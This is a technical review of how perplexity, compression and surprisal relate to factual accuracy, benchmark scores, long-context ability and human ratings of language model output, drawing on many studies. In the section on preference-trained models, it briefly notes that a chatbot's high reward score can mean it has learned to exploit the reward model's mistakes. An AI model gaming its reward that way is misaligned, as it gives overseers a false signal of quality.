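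Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, but classifiers trained on hidden states did only slightly worse. The errors they studied were on questions that the model had answered correctly under another prompt, so the hidden states may still have contained traces of the right answer. The hidden states of a model that has only ever linked Obama's birth to Chicago would contain no such trace.

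### Perplexity and the share of supported claims

Short answers are either right or wrong, but a generated article usually mixes true and false claims. FActScore measures its accuracy in two steps. A language model splits the text into short factual claims, and a model then checks each claim against a source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{total number of claims}}$$

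An article with ten claims, seven of them supported, scores 70%.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compares this score with perplexity. Differentially private training limits the influence of each training passage and adds random noise, so the finished model reveals little about any one passage. The researchers trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection. The articles included 231 on science and 124 on AI that had not been in GPT-J's original training data. Each model wrote several articles from each title. Llama 3.1 8B then split these into claims and checked the claims against the original Wikipedia article.

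On the science topics, the average FActScore fell from 56.1% without privacy protection to 53.6% and 53.5% at two levels of protection. On the AI topics, it fell from 37.7% to 33.8% and 31.6%. Yet the private models' texts often had lower perplexity. Many individual science texts with low perplexity had low FActScores, and many with high perplexity had high ones. The paper shows this in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient, and doesn't specify there which model computed the perplexity.

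FActScore is also a noisy measure. Human annotators checked some of the claims about AI topics. They agreed with the model on whether the source supported a claim at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.23 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between two humans. FActScore also counts a true claim as unsupported if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. Such noise would hide a weak relation with perplexity, so the plots can't rule one out, but they do show that perplexity was a poor substitute for checking claims.

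Entropy was no more reliable as a sign of falsehood. The private models spread their probabilities over more tokens, both on the new articles and on articles from GPT-J's original training data. Their accuracy fell on the new topics but hardly changed on the old ones, where the average FActScore was 30.4% without privacy protection and 29.5% and 30.6% with it. On the old topics, the most probable tokens were more similar between the private and ordinary models, so the flatter probabilities reduced accuracy less.

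Some false claims also recurred across samples, so detectors that look for disagreement between them miss these errors. When prompted with "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google DeepMind system that writes algorithms, the private models described a video game, and one repeatedly gave it two types of enemies.

### Why a well-fitted model errs on facts it saw once

Even a model trained only on true text will make errors if it predicts that text well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The proof uses a statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a large random sample appear only once, the next fact drawn from the same source has about a 20% chance of being new. A model that matches the source must therefore produce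 new statements about 20% of the time. The training text doesn't distinguish true new statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the model's new statements will be false.

The proof assumes that the *n* training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, contain no errors and state at most one such fact each. The model writes without a prompt. Given the training data, all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

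$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq MF - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's total probability with how often the source produces statements from that group. Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once, a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and a miscalibration of 0.01. The bound would be 0.2 − 0.01 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 18%.

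The bound says nothing about birthdays, because each person has only 364 wrong dates. The third term is then 300/364, or 0.82, and the right-hand side is negative. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version that does cover this case and also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers, and users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. With *N* training examples, again with a probability of at least 99%,

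$$\text{error rate} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *sr* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. *|E_c|* is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and δ measures miscalibration. For example, 20 million of 100 million statements about birthdays might concern people whose birthday appears only once, with δ equal to 0.01.

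| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of facts seen once | 0.2000 |
| Wrong dates, 2/364 | −0.0055 |
| Sample size, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | −0.0146 |
| Miscalibration, δ | −0.0100 |
| Minimum error rate | 0.170 |

The model must therefore give a wrong date at least 17% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the minimum is close to what is achievable. With only a million statements and the same proportions, the sample-size term would grow to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 7%.

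Training to reduce surprisal pushes δ towards zero. In the birthday example, δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates above 1/364 and the total that the training data gives to those same answers. If the model's total were too high, scaling these probabilities down would reduce the average surprisal, and if it were too low, scaling them up would. A flexible enough model will tend to learn these adjustments during training. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't remove these errors, and a model could avoid them only by predicting its training data less well.

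But the theory doesn't explain confident errors. A calibrated model whose training data lacked a person's birthday would spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, giving each a surprisal of about 8.5 bits. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. These wrong answers resemble the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues could detect fairly well.

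The bound also does not apply to every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times, or on arithmetic and other facts that follow rules. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so they suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store facts. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also strong, since a model can use the dates a person attended university to rule out most birth years.

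### Declining to answer

A model can avoid errors on unfamiliar questions by saying "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and declined to answer anything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense because it wouldn't imitate the training text, but most users wouldn't mind.

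Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. In their framework, a "fact" is any statement the source of the training data could produce, so a true statement the source would never make counts as a hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* uses a simple model to illustrate that poor calibration alone does not prevent errors. The model predicts each word from the previous one and was trained on 200 invented statements about people, foods and places. Repeating some training facts ten times made the model overconfident in true statements and slightly reduced its errors. Adding random noise also made it miscalibrated but increased its errors.

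Most tests score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and the other two earn none, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for a model that is 80% confident is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it should decline and score 0.

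This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to such errors.

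## Choosing between models by how well they predict text

Developers often have to choose between several models, or between versions of one model saved during training. One method that takes little compute is to compare their perplexity on the same text. Because the text is the same for every model, topic and rare words, which distort comparisons between claims, mostly don't affect the result. But the model that predicts text best isn't necessarily the one that answers the most questions correctly.

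### Bits per character

Models from different developers split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't comparable. Bits per character avoids the problem by dividing a text's total surprisal by its number of characters, *T*, instead of its number of tokens:

$$\mathrm{BPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i)$$

For example, an eight-letter word with a total surprisal of 4 bits has 0.5 bits per character, whether it is one token or two. Bits per byte instead divides the total surprisal by the number of bytes needed to store the text.

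*Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest that scores compact language models in bits per byte. The paper compares a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which cover about 2.4 bytes each, with one of 8,192 tokens, which cover about 3.7. If a model with the smaller vocabulary and one with the larger both score 1.2 bits per byte, their per-token perplexities are about 7.4 and 21.7.

### Compression and benchmark scores

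The best-known evidence for choosing models this way is a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, which compared 31 models, including the Llama 1, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on 12 benchmarks. They measured bits per character on text that matched the benchmarks: web pages for general knowledge, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Each collection had about 100 million characters or more and dated from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context makes text easier to predict but doesn't help with short questions.

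Models that needed fewer bits per character on average had higher average benchmark scores. The correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three fields, the correlation was about −0.95. It was also strong on most individual benchmarks, such as the trivia set TriviaQA (−0.95) and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (−0.89).

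The correlation for mathematics leaves out three Qwen models, whose scores were generally higher than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues had found signs that these models had trained on some of the benchmark problems. Excluding them is reasonable, but it shows that bits per character can't predict a score that comes from training on the test. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, as when they compared compression of GitHub code with scores on general knowledge. On this evidence, someone choosing a model for legal work should measure how well it compresses legal text.

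### Newer models

The relation still broadly holds for base models. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 of them, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on 7,000 samples of newly published text collected in July 2026. The rank correlation between compression ratio on technical text and accuracy on MMLU was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.94.

Model size could explain much of this. Larger models tend to compress text better and to know more, and in the same study a curve based only on the number of parameters accounted for 91.5% of the variation in compressed size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows how pooling models of different sizes can mislead. Across models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, the correlation between two measures of how well models predict text was 0.989, but only 0.057 after controlling for size.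 The figure of 0.88 also pools all sizes, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two models of eight billion parameters.

Which of two similarly sized models predicts better can depend on the text. On English fiction, Tan and colleagues measured a compression ratio of 10.3 for RWKV7-G1J-7.2B and 9.8 for Qwen3-8B. On mathematics papers, Qwen3-8B did better, with 16.3 against 15.3.

In programming, the relation broke down for newer models and returned only after some extra training. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the 2024 comparison with more recent code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that some models could solve the problems but gave answers in an unusable format, and that others scored higher because their pretraining had included examples of instructions and answers. They therefore briefly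 trained every model on up to 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' format. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

After this training, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the models' combined score. Under such a relation, each reduction of, say, 0.1 bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. The fit was clearly worse for individual tasks, and Xuyang and colleagues don't consider it accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its compression.

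These correlations don't cover instruction-tuned chatbots. Huang and colleagues left tuned models out because training on questions and answers makes a model less suited to predicting arbitrary text. Tan and colleagues also left them out, and note that compression doesn't capture the ability to follow instructions. A model can therefore become more useful while its perplexity on web pages gets worse. A base model's compression might still predict how good a chatbot it will become, but the early evidence Huang and colleagues cite covers only mathematics and Llama models.

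### Bits that don't affect the answer

Bits per byte removes only the most obvious effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. With the smaller vocabulary from the contest, such a model needs 10 bits for every 2.4 bytes, or 4.2 bits per byte, while with the larger one it needs 13 bits for every 3.7 bytes, or 3.5 bits per byte. Neither model has learned anything, but the larger vocabulary gives a lower score because its builders chose the tokens to cover common strings of letters.

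The tokenizer also matters after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed models with the same 24-layer design and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming benchmarks, and −0.30 for arithmetic word problems. Random variation between training runs partly explains why these correlations are weak, since scores differed only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar scores were the least noisy and had the weakest correlation.

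They explain this by splitting the surprisal of a correct answer into three parts: the bits needed to give any of the listed options, the bits needed to pick the right one, and the bits needed to word it in a particular way. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the first is correct, the answer has a surprisal of 4.6 bits. If another model gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the surprisal is only 1.3 bits. Both models make the correct option twice as likely as each of the others, so the whole difference comes from the total probability they give to the four options. In tests of 49 trained models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, the first part accounted for most of the difference between tokenizers.

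### Certain of one string, wrong about its neighbour

These studies look for a general tendency, which can have exceptions, and Veličković and colleagues prove that some exceptions are unavoidable. In their copying task, a model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string. At each step the model outputs the bit it gives the higher probability, and one wrong bit makes the copy wrong.

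The proof uses a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) about transformers, the design behind most current language models. The theorem requires a condition on how the model represents token positions, which most models in use satisfy. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ at a small enough share of positions, the model gives almost the same output probabilities for both. One bit is 10% of a ten-bit string but only 0.01% of a 10,000-bit string, so beyond some length, changing any single bit other than the last has almost no effect on the output.

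Now take a model that can copy a string of zeros of any length and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99.

1. Change one of the zeros in a very long string to a one.
2. Because the input has barely changed, the model still gives zero a probability of about 0.99 at every step, including the step where the one belongs.
3. The model writes only zeros, so its copy is wrong.
4. The correct copy now has one bit with a probability of about 0.01, while all the others still have about 0.99.

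The error raises the log-perplexity, the average surprisal per bit, by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx \frac{4.6}{N} \text{ nats}$$

With 1,000 bits, the log-perplexity is 0.0146 for the string the model copies incorrectly and 0.0101 for the one it copies correctly. With 10,000 bits, the log-perplexity of the incorrect copy falls to 0.0105. If the model is completely certain of the zeros, this value approaches zero as the string grows. Averaging hides the error, as it hides a single wrong token in a long report, but here the model's confidence on one string also causes the error on the other. Training won't easily correct the error either, because it contributes less to the average loss as the string grows.

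A model can avoid this problem by being less certain. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, a model must have either doubts, where it predicts without a clear margin, or dilemmas, where it fails to learn some very simple sequences. The theorem doesn't cover models that represent positions with numbers that grow without limit, and it leaves open whether writing out more reasoning steps for longer inputs would help. It also proves only that such errors occur at some length, which could be much longer than any text people use.

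Veličković and colleagues tested copying at practical lengths with a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which they asked to copy. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, both models' output probabilities for the two inputs became more alike, and the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

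Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early, a sign that it had miscounted. The results still followed the trend the theorem predicts, but only for one kind of string.

### How confidence can outweigh accuracy

Perplexity can also favour the worse model when each answer is a single token, so that there is no long text to average over. Veličković and colleagues show this with a model that answers questions with two possible answers and always gives its preferred one a probability of 1 − γ. Let *a* be the share of questions it gets right. On these, the correct answer has a surprisal of −log(1 − γ). On the rest, the correct answer is the one that got only γ, so its surprisal is −log γ. The average is

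$$\text{log-perplexity} = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a log-perplexity of 0.50 nats:

$$-0.80\ln 0.80 - 0.20\ln 0.20 \approx 0.50$$

A model with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has 0.70:

$$-0.85\ln 0.99 - 0.15\ln 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

Choosing by perplexity therefore selects the less accurate model. The more accurate model's log-perplexity is even slightly worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Almost all of its total comes from the 15% of questions it gets wrong, each of which adds 4.6 nats.

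Setting the log-perplexities of an old and a new model equal gives the accuracy that the new one needs to break even. If *L* is the old model's log-perplexity and 1 − γ′ is the new model's confidence, the required accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{L + \log\gamma'}{\log\gamma' - \log(1-\gamma')}$$

Plotting this accuracy against confidence gives an "iso-perplexity curve", on which all models have the same perplexity. These are some points on the curve for the model with 80% accuracy and 0.80 confidence.

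| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy needed for the same perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% |
| 0.95 | 84.7% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |

Selecting by perplexity rules out any model below the curve, even if it is more accurate than the old model. At a confidence of 0.99, that includes every model with an accuracy between 80% and 89.3%. A model with complete confidence would need to be right every time to avoid being ruled out.

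Too little confidence can also distort the choice. A model with 90% accuracy but a confidence of only 0.60 has a log-perplexity of 0.55, so it ranks below the model with 80% accuracy.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how people will use the model. A doctor who relies on the stated probabilities has good reason to avoid a model that gives its answers 99% probability but is right only 85% of the time. Someone who only reads the answers would want the more accurate model. In this simplified setting, lowering the 85% model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 leaves its answers unchanged but reduces its log-perplexity to 0.42, below the other model's. But this correction requires knowing how accurate the models are, which is already enough to rank them without perplexity.

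### Familiar and unfamiliar lengths

Real models' confidence varies from question to question, so Veličković and colleagues also checked how often perplexity misranks versions of a real model. They trained a transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a version every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and tested each on new strings, some of lengths seen in training and others of 128 bits.

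On strings of familiar length, the correlation between log-perplexity and F1 score was −0.94, so lower perplexity almost always meant better answers. On longer strings, the correlation was positive. The version with the best answers had one of the worst perplexities and one of the lowest average entropies, so it was among the most confident.

Transformers are known to do badly on parity with strings longer than those they trained on, so the versions may have scored about the same on 128-bit strings, which would make their ranking less reliable. All the versions also came from one training run. The experiment is better evidence that a strong correlation on familiar data can disappear on unfamiliar data than that it will usually reverse.

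### Long texts and key tokens

Perplexity has misled developers about how well models handle long documents. Several teams extended the amount of text their models could take in and cited low perplexity as evidence that the extension worked. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of context, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. This is possible because most words can be predicted from the few sentences before them.

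In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two models on a task that requires finding a number on a named line of a long text. Most of the expected answer only repeats the wording of the question. For both models, perplexity on the number itself tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the other tokens hardly did.

Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a separate evaluator model to find the tokens that matter. It computes each token's probability twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

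$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p_{\text{full}} > -2$$

A token counts as a key token if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable as the short context does and raises its probability above about 0.14. For example, a surname that last appeared 50 pages earlier would be a key token if it had a probability of 0.02 with the short context and 0.6 with the full text. A random serial number that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 meets the first condition but fails the second because it is still hard to predict. The new score, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on key tokens alone.

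Fang and colleagues computed both kinds of perplexity on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with scores on three long-text benchmarks. A useful measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that gain from the full text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
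| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Key tokens only, with the first threshold lowered from 2 to 1 | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.69 |

The choice of threshold matters, but even the weakest result for key tokens is far better than the result for ordinary perplexity. Key tokens also helped in training. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on long books and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with the full text, its accuracy on LongEval reached 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary training. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the gain was at most 2 percentage points.

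The method needs a capable evaluator to pick the key tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model, but when each model picked its own key tokens, the score no longer separated good models from bad ones. Scores also sometimes jump to extreme values when a text has few key tokens, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten.

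Ordinary perplexity can be a better choice than LongPPL for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested both measures on different styles of written-out reasoning with Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

Another option is to measure compression separately at different points in a document, as Tan and colleagues did for scientific papers. Between the first and second kilobyte, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed the text better than Qwen3-8B by 0.07% of the original size. Between the 16th and 32nd kilobyte, its compression was worse by 0.37%. RWKV7 carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size summary, while Qwen3 can access every earlier token, so a comparison on short passages would have missed Qwen3's advantage on long ones.

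## Human ratings of likely and unlikely text

Researchers compare models by how well they predict a given text. Someone writing with a model instead has to choose among the many texts it could produce, and the most probable ones may not be the best. Machine translation programs have traditionally searched for the most probable output, on the assumption that it would also be good. Testing that assumption requires human ratings of texts whose probability is known.

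### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings change as text goes from very improbable to very probable. They gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write 30 more tokens. They chose 100 continuations with widely varying log-likelihoods. A text's log-likelihood is the logarithm of its probability, or the negative of its total surprisal, so values closer to zero mean more probable text. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

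Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the "likelihood trap". If the logarithms are natural, ratings peaked at a perplexity of *e* to the power 58.09/30, or about 6.9. Text generated from one of their prompts, about a company that changed its phone menu to push customers towards email, illustrates both extremes of likelihood.

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
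|---|---|---|
| Nonsense: a string of garbled names | −229 | about 2,070 |
| Reasonable: a complaint that the company is making excuses | −86 | about 18 |
| Repetition: a few new words, then the prompt again | −23 | about 2 |

For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74 (a perplexity of about 12), while a repetitive one had a log-likelihood of −14 (a perplexity of about 1.6).

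Pretraining does little to prevent this. It penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to text that people wrote, but hardly at all for giving a high probability to text that nobody would write. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on one repetitive passage that never occurs in the training data. Every real text then loses 1% of its probability, which adds only 0.0145 bits to its total surprisal. Good text will therefore tend to be probable, but bad text can be probable too. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate what causes the trap, but they mention earlier work on translation that attributed it to bad examples in the training data and avoided it by training on a smaller, carefully checked collection.

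The general shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact turning point. Each plotted point averages the ratings of only five continuations, and the crowdworkers often disagreed about which label a continuation deserved. They agreed somewhat more when the researchers compared pairs of ratings, but kappa was still only 0.196. Group averages were more stable. Two pools of workers, one recruited at midnight and one at noon, preferred the same methods of generating text.

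The trap also affects little of the text GPT-2 produces by random sampling, since fewer than 0.5% of random samples had a log-likelihood above the turning point. A user would mainly encounter such text when a program searches for probable output.

### Equal likelihood, unequal quality

If ratings rise with likelihood up to a known point, a program could select text near that point. Zhang and colleagues built such a program, which they call selective sampling. It draws complete continuations from the model, discards any with a log-likelihood above −58.09, and keeps the more probable of the rest more often.

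They compared it with temperature sampling at temperatures below 1 and with two other common methods that adjust the choice of each token. Top-k sampling chooses among the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling chooses among the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. The comparison used more than 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 continuations. The researchers matched the methods by the variety of their output, measured by entropy.

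Selective sampling did worse than all three. Those three were about equally good when they produced varied text, and nucleus sampling was the best of them when the text was less varied. Plain random sampling from the model's own probabilities produced the most varied text and got the worst ratings.

The cutoff worked unevenly, removing almost no continuations for some prompts and nearly half for others. A second experiment suggested a deeper problem, that continuations with equal log-likelihoods can differ in quality. Crowdworkers compared pairs of such continuations, one from a standard sampling method and one from plain random sampling. They clearly preferred temperature sampling at 0.7 to random sampling, but the results for other settings were less clear.

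Both texts had the same total likelihood, so it can't explain that preference, but how the surprisal is spread over the text may. Thirty tokens with 2 nats of surprisal each have the same total as 29 tokens with 1.7 nats and one with 10.7, but the second text contains a token with a probability of about 1 in 44,000. Random sampling occasionally picks such tokens, and readers may notice them. A low temperature makes them rare.

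### The usual amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose a reason for the trap. People use language to convey information, so readers should expect a text to carry about as much information, measured as total surprisal, as human text usually does. Text with much less may seem boring, and text with much more may be hard to process.

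Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. That sequence has a surprisal of about 74 bits, while any sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has about 97, which is also the entropy of 100 tosses. The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so the result will almost certainly have close to 60 heads.

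Applied to a language model *q*, the hypothesis is that text that seems human will usually have a total surprisal close to the model's entropy:

$$\big|-\log q(y) - H(q)\big| \leq \varepsilon$$

This assumes that the model approximates human writing well. If it doesn't, the average surprisal of its own output may differ from that of human text.

Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories by a version of GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, a model that rewrites an input text. They generated text with several methods, some that search for probable output and others that sample at random. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria, which for the stories were fluency and naturalness. The researchers also drew 100 random samples from the model for each story prompt or news article. They used the average surprisal of these samples to estimate the entropy, and the standard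 deviation of the surprisals as ε.

For each prompt or article, they then counted how many of four texts, the human-written one and the three best-rated machine texts, fell within the interval. The share was higher than for random samples from the same model, a difference significant at the 1% level. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it (*p* < 0.001). The worst-rated texts mostly had far too little surprisal.

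The evidence is weaker for the other half of the hypothesis, that readers dislike text that is too surprising. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had surprisal above the interval, because nearly all the methods favour probable text. The results therefore mainly confirm that readers dislike text that is too predictable. Meister and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also report significance levels rather than the two shares, and a statistically significant difference can be small.

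A text can have the usual amount of information and still be bad. Random samples have the usual amount on average, because entropy is defined as their average surprisal, yet Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers rated them the worst. Meister and colleagues also treat seeming human as necessary but not sufficient for quality. Perplexity could at most help to reject text that is far too predictable or far too surprising.

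### Models trained on human preferences

When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they often use a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences, to score each answer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original probabilities. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied how these scores relate to an answer's probability under the model before preference training.

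In the ideal case, the finished model gives an answer *y* the probability

$$p_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here *p* is the original model, *r* is the reward, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β determines how closely the finished model stays to the original. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_+(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

In a large sample of answers from the finished model, the average of the left-hand side will almost certainly be close to minus the model's entropy, which is a fixed number. The averages of log *p* and *r*/β must therefore add up to about the same constant in every such sample, so samples with a higher average log *p* have a lower average reward. For example, if the constant is −40 and β is 1, a sample with an average log *p* of −50 has an average reward of 10, and one with −45 has an average reward of 5.

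Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the sampling method. Tan and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness to answer 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Higher temperatures produced answers that were less probable under the original model but had higher average rewards. Across large samples of answers, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Among individual answers, however, the rank correlation was +0.38, so more probable answers tended to have higher rewards.

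This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when one compares the groups. Here the groups are the sampling settings. If one draws many random samples of answers under a single setting, the sample averages correlate just as the individual answers do, so the negative correlation must come from differences between settings. Tan and colleagues calculated it from 50,000 resampled collections, but these came from only 25 settings, so the evidence is weaker than 50,000 independent collections would provide.

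The proof also doesn't guarantee a straight line across settings, because its constant is fixed for one distribution and changing the sampling method changes the distribution. The strong correlation is therefore mostly an experimental finding, and at least one comparison goes against it. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 excludes fewer improbable tokens than a threshold of 0.90, so its answers should have had higher rewards if the correlation held, but their rewards were lower.

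"Quality" in this experiment means the reward model's score, and no people rated the answers. A high score can also mean that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With GPT-2, less random sampling generally improved human ratings, whereas in this experiment higher temperatures raised the rewards. Tan and colleagues found an even stronger correlation of −0.97 in a model that learned directly from preferences without a reward model. But they had to calculate the reward from the probabilities of the original and finished models. That reward rises whenever the original model's probability falls and the finished model's stays the same, so some of the negative correlation comes from the calculation itself.

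### Repetition and fluency

Newer scoring models still assign very low perplexity to repetitive text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making a model write about a given concept or avoid toxic language. The methods included instructions, extra training, and steering, which changes the model's hidden states as it writes. When steering got base models to write about a concept, it often made them repeat the concept's name.

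Studies of steering usually use perplexity to check fluency. Macocco and colleagues computed it with OLMo 2 13B, an open model that had not generated the texts. These are five of their examples.

| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated many times | 4.29 |
| Two simple statements about carrots | 5.15 |
| A statement about London's finance industry and population | 14.41 |
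| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and a grammatical question has the highest. The question is short, so the model has little context to predict from, and "carrot" is an unlikely word after "the sound of the".

Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with average fluency. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored fluency, and its scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on about 1,200 texts (kappa 0.62). This correlation rules out a steady upward or downward trend, but not a curve that rises and then falls, as in the likelihood trap. The examples fit such a curve at low perplexity, where there was both repetition and simple, fluent text. At high perplexity, some texts were fluent but ornate.

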